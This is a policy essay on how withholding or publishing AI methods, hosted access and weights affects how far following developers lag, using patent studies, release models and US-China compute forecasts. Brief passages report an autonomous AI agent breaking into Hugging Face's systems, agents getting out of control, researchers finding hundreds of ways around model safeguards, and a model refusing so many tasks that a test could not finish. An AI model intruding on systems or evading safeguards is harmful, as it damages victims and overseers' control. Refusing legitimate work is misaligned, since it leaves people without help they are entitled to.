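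Mythos Preview looks like a better test, because Anthropic let almost nobody query it. If hosted access helped a lot, open-weight developers should have taken unusually long to match it. They took five to seven months. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, using closed models that anyone could query, and in December it judged that the gap had "broadly held".

But followers could query GPT-5.5 by the end of April (Willison, 2026) and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, by early July. Both were available before either open-weight match appeared, so restricting one model didn't cut followers off from outputs of that quality for long.

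Hosted access can also lengthen the lag by removing a reason to build a copy, since a lack of access motivated several of the groups that copied GPT-2 and GPT-3. This applies to people who want to use or study a model, but a company that wants to sell a competing model has a reason to build one even if it has access.

The evidence is consistent with hosted access having a modest effect, but it is too weak to rule out a large effect for developers short of chips.

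### Does showing a capability shorten it?

Followers' own accounts are the best evidence here. The RoseTTAFold, Gopher and R1 teams all acknowledged the leader's result, but each had learned more than the result alone. Baek's group had heard a talk, DeepMind could read the GPT-3 paper, and DeepSeek knew that o1 used reinforcement learning.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case in which the announcement made no difference to how quickly competitors matched the model. GPT-4 is probably another, because by 2023 the large developers already believed in scaling up. A demonstration seems to matter when competitors doubt that an approach works or will pay for itself, and much less when they are already pursuing it.

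Every system in the table had a public demonstration, so there is no case without one for comparison. The closest substitute is the period between the end of training and publication. OpenAI kept GPT-3 and GPT-4 to itself for about seven months each (the GPT-3 date is a rough estimate), and no rival announced a model as capable in either period. Rivals may have needed to see the result before they reacted, but it is equally plausible that OpenAI was more than seven months ahead.

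### How fast industrial secrets leak

Economists have better data on disclosure in older industries, where they can compare thousands of inventions. It helps to start with how long a secret lasts when a company tries to keep it.

Using data from 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield reported in 1985 that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of what the product or process was and how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

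These figures measure when rivals had the information, not when they had a competing product. They come from a single survey, which did not compare firms that disclosed more with firms that disclosed less. Still, they suggest that withholding a method in those industries delayed rivals' knowledge of it by about a year at most.

AI secrets may leak faster, as the unconfirmed leak of GPT-4's design after four months suggests. Followers in 2026 catch up in three to six months, so a leak that took a full year would come too late to explain their speed. They must be learning the important parts sooner or working them out for themselves.

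Secrecy seems to reduce what rivals learn. In *R&D Spillovers, Appropriability and R&D Intensity*, Cohen and Walsh (2000) analysed a 1994 survey of US manufacturers with 1,489 completed questionnaires from heads of research units. In industries where secrecy protected innovations more effectively, fewer respondents said that information from rivals had suggested new projects. Industries also differ in many other ways, and the statistical model can allow for only some of them, so a change in the law gives a cleaner comparison.

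### Publishing patent applications after 18 months

Before November 2000, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. A new law then required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing. Applicants could opt out if they gave up patent protection abroad, and 8.6% of the successful ones did.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, used European patents as a control group. They took 316,563 US patents filed between 1998 and 2003 and paired them with European applications for the same inventions. The European office had published after 18 months all along, so the law changed the timing for only one twin in each pair. The effect is the difference between two changes:

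$$\text{effect} = (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) - (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}})$$

Here $U$ is the average outcome for the US patents and $E$ is the average for their European twins. A recession or a run of unusually good inventions would affect both twins, so it largely cancels out.

The main outcome was how often other inventors' later patents cited each patent, a rough measure of how much they built on it. After the law, US patents received fewer citations over three years, but 5.7% more over five years and 14.7% more over ten. The three-year decrease is probably because the researchers counted from disclosure, which for older patents usually happened at grant, when a patent attracts extra attention.

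The wait for follow-on patents became 25–29% shorter. A typical US patent had waited 30 to 33 months for its first citation, so the wait fell by roughly eight or nine months. The journal version of *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) estimates that applications were published about a year and a half earlier. Each month of earlier publication therefore brought follow-on work forward by about half a month. Even that may be too high, because some inventors may have known about the earlier work but been unable to cite it until it was public.

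Two other results make it more likely that publication caused the change. There was no significant increase in how often companies cited their own patents after the law, which is what we'd expect if the law helped only outsiders. The effect was larger in fields where patents had previously stayed secret longest.

The law also seems to have reduced duplication. Very similar patents became less similar, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, presumably because they could see sooner that somebody else had already invented the same thing. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that biomedical companies licensed inventions about ten months sooner after the same law took effect. Publication helped them find technology they could buy instead of building their own.

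The European office was already publishing the inventions in the study, so anyone who searched its records could read them. US publication still increased citations. Information evidently spreads further when it appears where people normally look, which fits the way GPT-3 attracted little attention until users began posting demonstrations.

### Wartime secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, about one in every 25 filed. The orders covered inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Inventors who disclosed their invention faced up to two years in prison. The office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

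Officials had picked these inventions for secrecy because they were important, so comparing them directly with other patents would be misleading. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) instead compared applications that were kept secret for different lengths of time, from up to five years for those filed in 1940 to only months for those filed in 1945. Gross measured how each group did against non-secret applications from the same year and technical field, and left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents remained secret after the war.

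Across all the patents, longer secrecy had no detectable effect on whether later patents cited them. It did affect citations to patents from inventors and firms outside the government's wartime research programme. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, relative to comparable non-secret patents. Contractors in the programme could get permission to share secret inventions with other suppliers, which may be why longer secrecy had no visible effect on their patents.

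The loss of follow-on work was temporary. Patents with shorter secrecy received more citations from inventions filed three to four years later, but the difference then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but didn't cause the ideas to be permanently forgotten. The patent office recorded citations only from 1947, so the study misses any earlier follow-on work.

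Gross also checked whether the inventions had stayed secret. He identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and tracked them in other patents and in Google Books. Before 1945, words from secret patents appeared no more often than the others, but their use jumped once the office lifted the secrecy orders. This is good evidence that the information stayed out of public view, though it can't rule out leaks to foreign intelligence services, which would not have published what they knew.

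### What carries over to AI

These studies make it much more credible that disclosing a method speeds up other people's work. In both patent studies a government set the timing of disclosure, so the results don't depend on which companies chose to be open. The studies also suggest that secrecy delays follow-on work without preventing it.

The 14.7% increase in citations can't be converted into months of replication lag for AI, because a citation may come from an improvement, a distant application or a competing product. The patent effects also appeared over three to ten years, by which time an AI model is obsolete.

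The effect may be larger in AI. A patent discloses how an invention works but bars competitors from copying it for years. AI papers seldom come with that restriction. Shevlane notes that researchers who publish at AI conferences can only ask for a citation when others use their ideas, and that few of them apply for patents. Researchers also expect one another to post their code, which is far easier to reuse than a patent's description.

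A shortage of compute slows replication, because a rival without enough chips can't use even a clear description of a method. AI companies can't keep secrets the way the wartime patent office did. They rely on contracts and their employees' discretion, and rivals can hire those employees.

None of this research covers anything like hosted access or released weights. A competitor in those studies could buy a rival's product and take it apart, but it couldn't use the product to generate thousands of training examples for its own, or copy the whole product by downloading it. The AI cases are therefore nearly the only evidence on these forms of disclosure.

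### Ranking the forms of disclosure

The ranking below is a judgement about how much each form of disclosure shortens the time until others have a comparable model. It assumes a follower with a reasonable amount of compute.

| Place | Form of disclosure | Probable effect on the lag | Confidence in this place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | Nearly eliminates the wait to run the model, but does much less for training an equal from scratch | High |
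| 2 | Detailed description of the method | Saves months for followers without a similar project, and less for close rivals | Moderate |
| 3 | Hosted access for anyone | Saves compute late in training, but nobody has measured the months | Low |
| 4 | Training code and data, on top of a described method | Saves weeks to months, mostly for small groups | Low |
| 5 | Announcement with test results | Usually saves little, but can save many months if rivals doubted the approach | Low |
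| 6 | Restricted access, on top of an announcement | Adds very little unless outputs or weights leak | Moderate |

A described method ranks above hosted access partly because the patent studies provide evidence of its effect that is independent of the AI cases. The order could easily be reversed for a small developer that has a good base model and can see the full reasoning of the leader's model, as DeepSeek's experiment with R1's outputs suggests.

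Training code and data might also deserve a higher place. Cottier's estimates of what GPT-3's code would have saved are modest, but language-model developers rarely release their training data, so there is little evidence of what a rival could do with it.

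## What the evidence means for decisions to publish, host or release

Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get something equivalent. Commey therefore judges a restriction by whom it delays. A state agency may be able to steal the weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one, but a small hospital that wants to protect its network usually can't do any of these.

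### How much delay a restriction buys

In Commey's model of competing routes, each route has a constant chance per month of delivering, and the expected wait is one over the sum of those rates. Suppose a follower could distil one leading developer's model, distil a second leader's model, or wait for somebody else to release comparable weights. Alone, these routes would take 12, 12 and 6 months on average. Together they take

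$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6}} = 3 \text{ months}$$

If the first leader blocks distillation, the expected wait rises from three months to four. If the second leader also blocks it, the expected wait rises to six. A developer therefore gains more delay from blocking distillation when its rivals do too.

Assuming a constant chance of success makes slow routes look more useful than they are. It implies that a route averaging 12 months has an 8% chance of delivering in the first month, which is far too high for a route such as training a frontier model from scratch. If every route took exactly its average time, the follower would always get the capability from the six-month route, and blocking distillation would gain no time. The real gain from the first restriction is probably between zero and one month.

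### When restriction favours attackers

Commey mainly compares well-equipped adversaries, who find substitutes at rate $\lambda_S$, with the many separate organisations that defend themselves, which find them at rate $\lambda_D$. Under restriction, the adversaries have the capability for longer on average than the defenders if $\lambda_S > \lambda_D$.

The chance that a group still has no substitute after time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Releasing the model today therefore adds, on average,

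$$\Delta C = q\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

to what the group can do at that time, where $q$ is how useful the model is to it. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries need six months on average and defenders need two years. After one year,

$$e^{-2} \approx 0.14 \text{ (adversaries)}, \qquad e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61 \text{ (defenders)}$$

If the model is equally useful to the defenders and the adversaries, releasing it benefits the defenders over four times as much, and withholding it mainly holds the defenders back.

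That doesn't make release the better choice. If the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release adds 0.68 for adversaries and still only 0.61 for defenders. Release also gives nearly the full benefit to opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money and almost no other way to get the capability. And nobody can recall the weights if the decision turns out to be wrong.

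Commey adds these costs, along with the general benefits of access, and compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs.

| Policy | When it tends to come out best | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Release weights with few restrictions | Very little opportunistic misuse | 6.8% |
| Release weights with safeguards | Moderate misuse, especially if adversaries find substitutes quickly | 43.6% |
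| Give selected defenders access first, then release weights | Higher misuse | 31.3% |
| Keep the model hosted or restricted | Severe misuse and slow adversaries | 18.3% |

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data, so the share of input combinations in which an option is best is not a probability. The shares also depend heavily on the input ranges. Keeping the model hosted or restricted is the best option in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

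Two other assumptions in Commey's model matter a great deal. The first is that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but a rival's open-weight release reaches both groups on the same day, which would shrink the difference between them. The second is that a substitute is either adequate or useless, but followers often match a leader at finding software flaws before they match it at exploiting them.

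The missing rates can't be estimated from the measured gaps between open and closed models. Those gaps are based on when a comparable model came out, and a criminal group or a hospital may have needed much more or much less time to get one working. Without those rates, the model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

### What defenders must do with a head start

Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate $\mu$ and the head start lasts for time $\tau$, the probability is

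$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

In Commey's example, speed of deployment matters far more than the length of the head start. Defenders need two years on average, adversaries need three months, and the head start lasts one year. The chance of success is about 11%, and making the head start permanent would barely change it. Cutting the defenders' average to three months would raise the chance to about 50%.

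Commey recommends making early access depend on results, such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered. By that standard, the months Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview were useful only to the extent that their fixes reached users.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether potential attackers would get the knowledge even if it weren't published, and whether they could use it. They ask the same about defenders, as well as whether a good fix exists and how hard it is to spread.

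Software flaws score well on these tests because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. In other fields, defenders have fewer options. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. No patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice, which criminals exploited when they used AI to imitate a chief executive on the phone.

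Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They were writing mainly about generated text and speech. Much of the concern in 2026 is about hacking, where good fixes often exist. Their framework is therefore somewhat more favourable to publishing research on software flaws, provided the fixes arrive in time.

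They also argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who falls in that zone depends on what is released. A scientific insight helps strong laboratories that had narrowly missed it, code helps less skilled groups, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. This matches the cases fairly well. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 needed its paper, while Google, which was already working on similar models, needed it much less.

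One common argument for publishing is that somebody else will soon release the same thing anyway. Commey treats other developers' releases as a reason that withholding is less useful, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this argument out and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

The distillation example supports both positions. A developer that holds back alone delays the follower by a month, which it can fairly call a small gain. But if both leaders reason that way, the follower gets the capability three months sooner than if both had held back. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule works well when a few developers control a capability and can expect one another to follow the rule, but badly when one of them is committed to releasing its weights, because the others then give up the benefits of openness for very little delay.

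### The case for guarding methods and datasets

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier is concerned with who will lead, and by how much, when someone builds AI powerful enough to transform society. He wants fewer developers close to the lead and thinks developers should consider the harm from publishing anything that helps others catch up. He ranks algorithmic ideas as the most important to guard, followed by training data, models, software tools and training code.

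Cottier puts ideas and data ahead of the models themselves because he worries mainly about who builds the next model, and weights help less with building it than ideas and data do.

He makes several proposals:

- Developers should stop releasing large new datasets. If there is demand, they could let outsiders train models on the data without giving them a copy.
- Leading developers should talk privately about the risks of disclosing important ideas. Cottier gives a 20% chance (90% interval: 1% to 50%) that such talks would keep one idea a year unpublished that was as important as DeepMind's finding on model size, which cut the compute needed for a GPT-3-level model about threefold.
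- Developers should spend more on security, although he hasn't studied the costs in detail.

Cottier holds these views tentatively and thinks controlling access to compute deserves more attention than any of them. His best evidence comes from Google and DeepMind, which mainly needed to learn that a model like GPT-3 was worth building.

The argument for keeping methods secret has weakened since 2022. Rivals matched o1-preview within months although OpenAI withheld its method, and DeepSeek then published a method of its own. An American developer that keeps its ideas secret can't stop a Chinese one from discovering and publishing similar ideas. Cottier had expected that if compute became less of an obstacle, secrecy about methods would matter more, but the spread of capabilities would become harder to limit overall.

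### The case for openness

Shevlane and Dafoe leave the general benefits of publishing out of their calculation and warn that these may outweigh a loss of security. Published research speeds up science and economic growth. It also lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which they need to know to hold the laboratories to account.

Open weights increase competition and let customers run a model on their own computers, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. Commey cites Meta's report that running Llama 3.1 405B this way cost about half as much as using GPT-4o.

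Developers also have financial reasons to misjudge how releasing a model affects security, so their preferences are not a reliable guide to what is best for the public. A company that hosts its model instead of releasing the weights earns subscription income whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A company that releases weights may be trying to undercut a rival's product while other people bear the harm from misuse.

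The strongest recent example of openness helping defence comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack code. It completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own servers.

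People disagree about the Hugging Face case. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete its hacking test.

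Both results fit Hugging Face's experience, since the lack of refusals that makes GLM-5.2 useful to an attacker also made it useful to the company's investigators. But defenders don't necessarily need public weights for this. Commey suggests that a provider could offer identified emergency responders a mode with fewer refusals, or critical organisations could keep a vetted private model ready. These arrangements would work for a national response team or a power company, but would be less help to a small organisation that had arranged nothing before an attack.

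### Choosing what to disclose

The cases suggest that a developer that withholds its method will mostly delay groups that have enough compute but no similar project under way. Ordinary users lose little, because they don't need to know how a model was trained, but outside researchers can't check the work or build on it.

Hosted access gives users most of a model's practical value and lets the developer change or withdraw that access later. The Next Web reports that researchers at Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so hosting doesn't prevent misuse, but it lets the developer repair the safeguards afterwards. Hosting also exposes the model to distillation, in which others train their own models on its outputs. How much this helps followers is uncertain, and it probably doesn't justify closing a useful service to everyone.

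Timing matters most in a decision to release weights, because a release is permanent. Waiting makes little sense if equally capable weights are already public. If they aren't, the release date determines when people who can't get the capability any other way, including opportunistic attackers, will have it.

Commey recommends that the developer write down which groups a decision affects, what alternatives each group has, and over what period it is comparing them. The developer should also state what would lead it to reopen the decision, such as new foreign model weights, a large fall in running costs, or defenders failing to install promised fixes. The decision would still involve guesswork, but others could check the guesses later.

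### Announcing a discovery without the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

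Five days earlier, Anthropic had published a different set of cryptographic results. As Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one of its four papers described how a future quantum computer could attack two "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist such machines. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. So Anthropic published this attack, which nobody can carry out, but withheld one that affects systems in use.

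That choice is easy to defend with Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. Publishing the method would help attackers much more than defenders, because operators can switch to the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, without knowing how the attack works. But adoption is slow, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later, so switching in 2027 won't protect messages that someone recorded in 2026.

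A useful warning has to tell people what to replace, which reveals part of the secret. The NSA's advisory of 2 December didn't name a broken algorithm, but listed the kinds that operators should look for. The list included 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common type of encryption, but not larger curves or RSA, another common type. From this, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred the same day that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already preferred larger curves and RSA.

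By 5 December the rumours were more detailed. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reported speculation that a new algorithm had reduced the security of 256-bit curves from 128 bits to 85. Each bit doubles the work of an attack, so this would make an attack easier by a factor of

$$2^{128 - 85} = 2^{43} \approx 9 \text{ trillion}$$

Cook estimated that it would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion. The figures remain unconfirmed, but Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, cites a New York Times report of 7 December that the weakness does affect elliptic curves. The likely target became public within five days of the advisory, though the method stayed secret.

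If a laboratory with a strong model of its own knows that an attack exists, roughly what it works against, and that AI models found it, it can search for the attack with much less fear of wasting compute. A criminal group without such a model can do almost nothing with the same information.

The separate discoveries suggest that other laboratories could succeed too. According to the sources Tangermann cites, Anthropic knew of the weakness by October at the latest, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. No public disclosure could have helped OpenAI in that time. It may have been working in parallel or may have heard privately that there was something to find. The dates the companies withheld would help settle which.

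Keeping the details secret also caused problems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes fears spreading online that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Some operators also got more information than others. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, saying his company had been briefed. Smaller operators had to rely on the advisory and other people's guesses.

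Anthropic and OpenAI argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) relayed reports in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that the leading laboratories had paused this work at the US government's request. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. A pause makes sense if theft is an adversary's fastest way to get these results, because it leaves fewer of them to steal. But if the adversary's own models are nearly good enough to find the attack, a pause gains little time and leaves defenders knowing less about which systems to replace first.

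## Forecasting the gap between leading and following developers

Whether a pause or a restriction is worthwhile depends on how far behind the followers will be when it ends. The simplest forecast is that the lag will stay the same as it is today. This is reasonable for the next few months but poor for the next few years, because it relies on leaders disclosing as much as they do now, followers keeping the same access to compute, and leaders progressing at the same pace. In late 2026, disclosure and access to compute were changing, and the leaders' pace may have been too.

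Even today's lag is uncertain. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot released it on 23 October, according to Raschka's figures. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) found that the same model scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed on 23 April, six months earlier.

Forecasts of an unchanged lag have held up reasonably well so far. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, put the best Chinese developer about six months behind in mid-2026, and CAISI later measured a lag of about six months for GLM-5.2. In February, *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) called a continuing lag of six to nine months by far the most likely outcome for open models. Lambert also acknowledged that open models had stayed much closer to the frontier than he and many other experts had expected, since the American laboratories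 could spend so much more.

### What a constant lag means when progress speeds up

scaling01 puts the doubling time for the length of software task that AI models can complete at about four months. With a constant lag of six months, a doubling time of $d$ months puts the leader ahead by a factor of $2^{6/d}$:

| Doubling time | Leader's tasks are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 |
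| 3 months | 4 |
| 2 months | 8 |
| 1 month | 64 |

The lag would probably not stay constant, though, because a follower has to speed up as much as the leader to remain six months behind. Suppose the leader goes from doubling every four months to doubling every two, while the follower continues at the old pace. The follower starts one and a half doublings behind. After a year, the leader has gained six doublings and the follower three, so the gap has grown to four and a half. The follower is now where the leader was nine months ago, so the usual backward-looking lag has risen only from six months to nine. But the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current level at its own pace has risen from six months to 18.

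Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the leaders are speeding up in this way. In September, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain discussed the laboratories' published evidence with Lambert in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026). Denain was most struck by the finding that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on its coding agent every month. He took this as a sign that they found the agent very useful, but not as strong evidence of a runaway acceleration within six months. By December, tilmanr and Schaeffer were citing newer assessments that pointed to faster progress. A forecast should therefore cover both a steady pace and a faster one.

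### Own progress and borrowed progress

tilmanr and Schaeffer think that "how many months behind?" is the wrong question for anyone considering a slowdown. They want American companies to slow down even without a deal with China, so what they need to know is how the gap would change if the leaders did so. That depends on how much of the followers' progress is their own and how much they draw from the leaders.

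The equation in *Agreements Have a Clock* makes the same split, and it shows why today's lag can't answer the question. If both developers move at a steady pace, the gap settles where the follower's own progress plus what it borrows equals the leader's progress. Measured in months, the lag is then

$$\text{lag} = \frac{1 - s}{\delta}$$

where $s$ is the follower's own speed as a share of the leader's and $\delta$ is the fraction of the gap that borrowing closes each month. Very different followers can have the same lag. The numbers below are invented, but all three followers are five months behind.

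| Follower | $s$ | $\delta$ | Lag if the leader halves its speed | Lag if the follower's own speed halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly borrows | 0.1 | 0.18 | 4.4 months | 5.3 months |
| Does half its own work | 0.5 | 0.10 | Shrinks towards zero | 7.5 months |
| Mostly independent | 0.9 | 0.02 | Overtakes after 11 months | 27.5 months |

The lags in months are long-run values, and the independent follower would take many years to fall 27.5 months behind. A leader can slow down quite safely if its follower mostly borrows, because the follower slows down too. But if the follower is mostly independent, a leader that halves its speed loses its lead within a year.

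Nobody has measured $s$ for any real developer. The middle row probably best describes the leading Chinese companies, since distillation seems to help them without being the main reason they keep up, but this is a guess.

Besides distillation and smuggled chips, tilmanr and Schaeffer count returning employees and the help that Chinese engineers get from using American models as American-derived. If American laboratories slowed down, distillation would gradually yield less, because there would be fewer new abilities to copy, but smuggled chips would remain just as useful. In forecasting the effects of a slowdown, the chips therefore belong with the follower's own resources. A forecaster who counts them as borrowed will underestimate how much progress the follower would still make, and so the risk of slowing down.

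### Does compute matter more than a few months' lead?

After several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents got out of control, the heads of some leading AI companies called for "pacing the frontier". *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, defines this as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack argues that the United States can do this without losing its main advantage over China, which is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that its research lead of a few months matters less.

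Other estimates of the ratio are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten.

More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and put more AI systems to work on research, but the gain is less than proportional. Both countries also divide their compute among several companies. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. These figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute:

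$$\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.87$$

An American laboratory could therefore match its rival's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

This can be checked against an actual proposal. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor verify it, and shift compute away from research on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that capping such research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid acceleration driven by AI systems doing AI research) by a year. A year is longer than any of the estimates of the American lead, so the cap looks at first as if it would hand the lead to China. But with 3.5 times the compute, the capped laboratory would still have

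$$0.15 \times 3.5 \approx 0.53$$

of its Chinese rival's total compute for this research. If the rival spent half of its own compute on research, the two would be about equally fast. The American laboratory would stop extending its lead, but it would lose ground only through what the rival borrowed.

Parrack's other argument concerns deployment. Even with models of equal quality, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including ones that defend against cyberattacks. If China put half its compute into research and the United States spent the same amount, the ratio of what they had left would be

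$$\frac{9 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 17$$

This counts the research spending once for the whole country. If three American laboratories each spent that much, the ratio would be 15, so the conclusion hardly changes.

One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies, as competitors, could not. Four Chinese laboratories of the size Parrack assumes would together have slightly more compute than the leading American one, and the American advantage of nine to one would do little for any single American company.

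Another is that export controls might fail during a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China's chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, because the most advanced production needs machines that only one company, based in the Netherlands, has built. Chinese domestic production is therefore unlikely to eliminate the compute advantage in those years. Smuggling chips and renting them overseas are more immediate ways around the controls.

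The United States might slow down too much and lose its lead by accident. This is more likely if nobody knows how large the lead is, and the estimates for K3.1 Pro alone differ by more than four months. Abu Baker thinks a slowdown of about a month is safe and needs coordination only among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), also thinks the country can slow down, but says it must make a serious effort to secure restraint from China in return.

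American companies have had far more compute for years, yet their lead has stayed at a few months, which is another reason to doubt the compute argument. Extra compute may help only a little, and Lambert wonders whether each further gain in performance requires multiplying compute. Or followers may have made up the difference by copying from the leaders. In that case the compute advantage would start to matter once the copying stopped, and Parrack accepts that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can distil models or steal weights and research secrets. The compute argument is convincing for a short slowdown by laboratories with good security, but Parrack says the leading laboratories are not on track to be able to stop a state from stealing from them.

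### Forecasts under chip controls and a distillation crackdown

Most recent estimates of the American lead are close to Lambert's. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that in October Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put it at about six months. In November, Wang put it at six to nine months.

Later that month the outlook for Chinese developers worsened. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of advanced computing power that Chinese companies use in overseas data centres. American developers were also getting better at blocking distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites both pressures and says the lag could reach nine months, which is the top of the range that Lambert and Wang already considered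 normal.

The most specific evidence comes from people familiar with two of the companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, adds that Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and the chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

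Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag, which is the lag at release plus half the interval. If every new Moonshot model were 64 days behind when its weights came out, as K3.1 Pro was, the averages would be

$$64 + \frac{183}{2} \approx 155 \text{ days}, \qquad 64 + \frac{365}{2} \approx 247 \text{ days}$$

Doubling the interval would raise the average from about five months to about eight, even if each model were as close to the frontier as before. This assumes nobody else releases a better model in between, so it is an upper estimate for followers as a group.

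These reports warrant caution because the sources are anonymous, Moonshot's expectation depends on a complete cut-off, and the rule requires licences without banning the trade outright. Followers also adapt. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times its size. But the delay to GLM-5.5, though reported by one unnamed person, is some of the first direct evidence that blocking distillation slows a strong developer down.

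Anthropic has described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens chip controls, disrupts distillation and keeps its lead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese companies catch up to the frontier. Neither scenario covers the possibility that controls succeed on chips but fail on distillation, or the reverse. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from the policies in the first scenario.

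### Unreleased models

These figures all compare public models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do hold such models, the gap between public models understates the true gap.

A forum comment from the spring, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, estimated the gap at under two months for released models, but about six months when including Mythos, which Anthropic already had internally in February.

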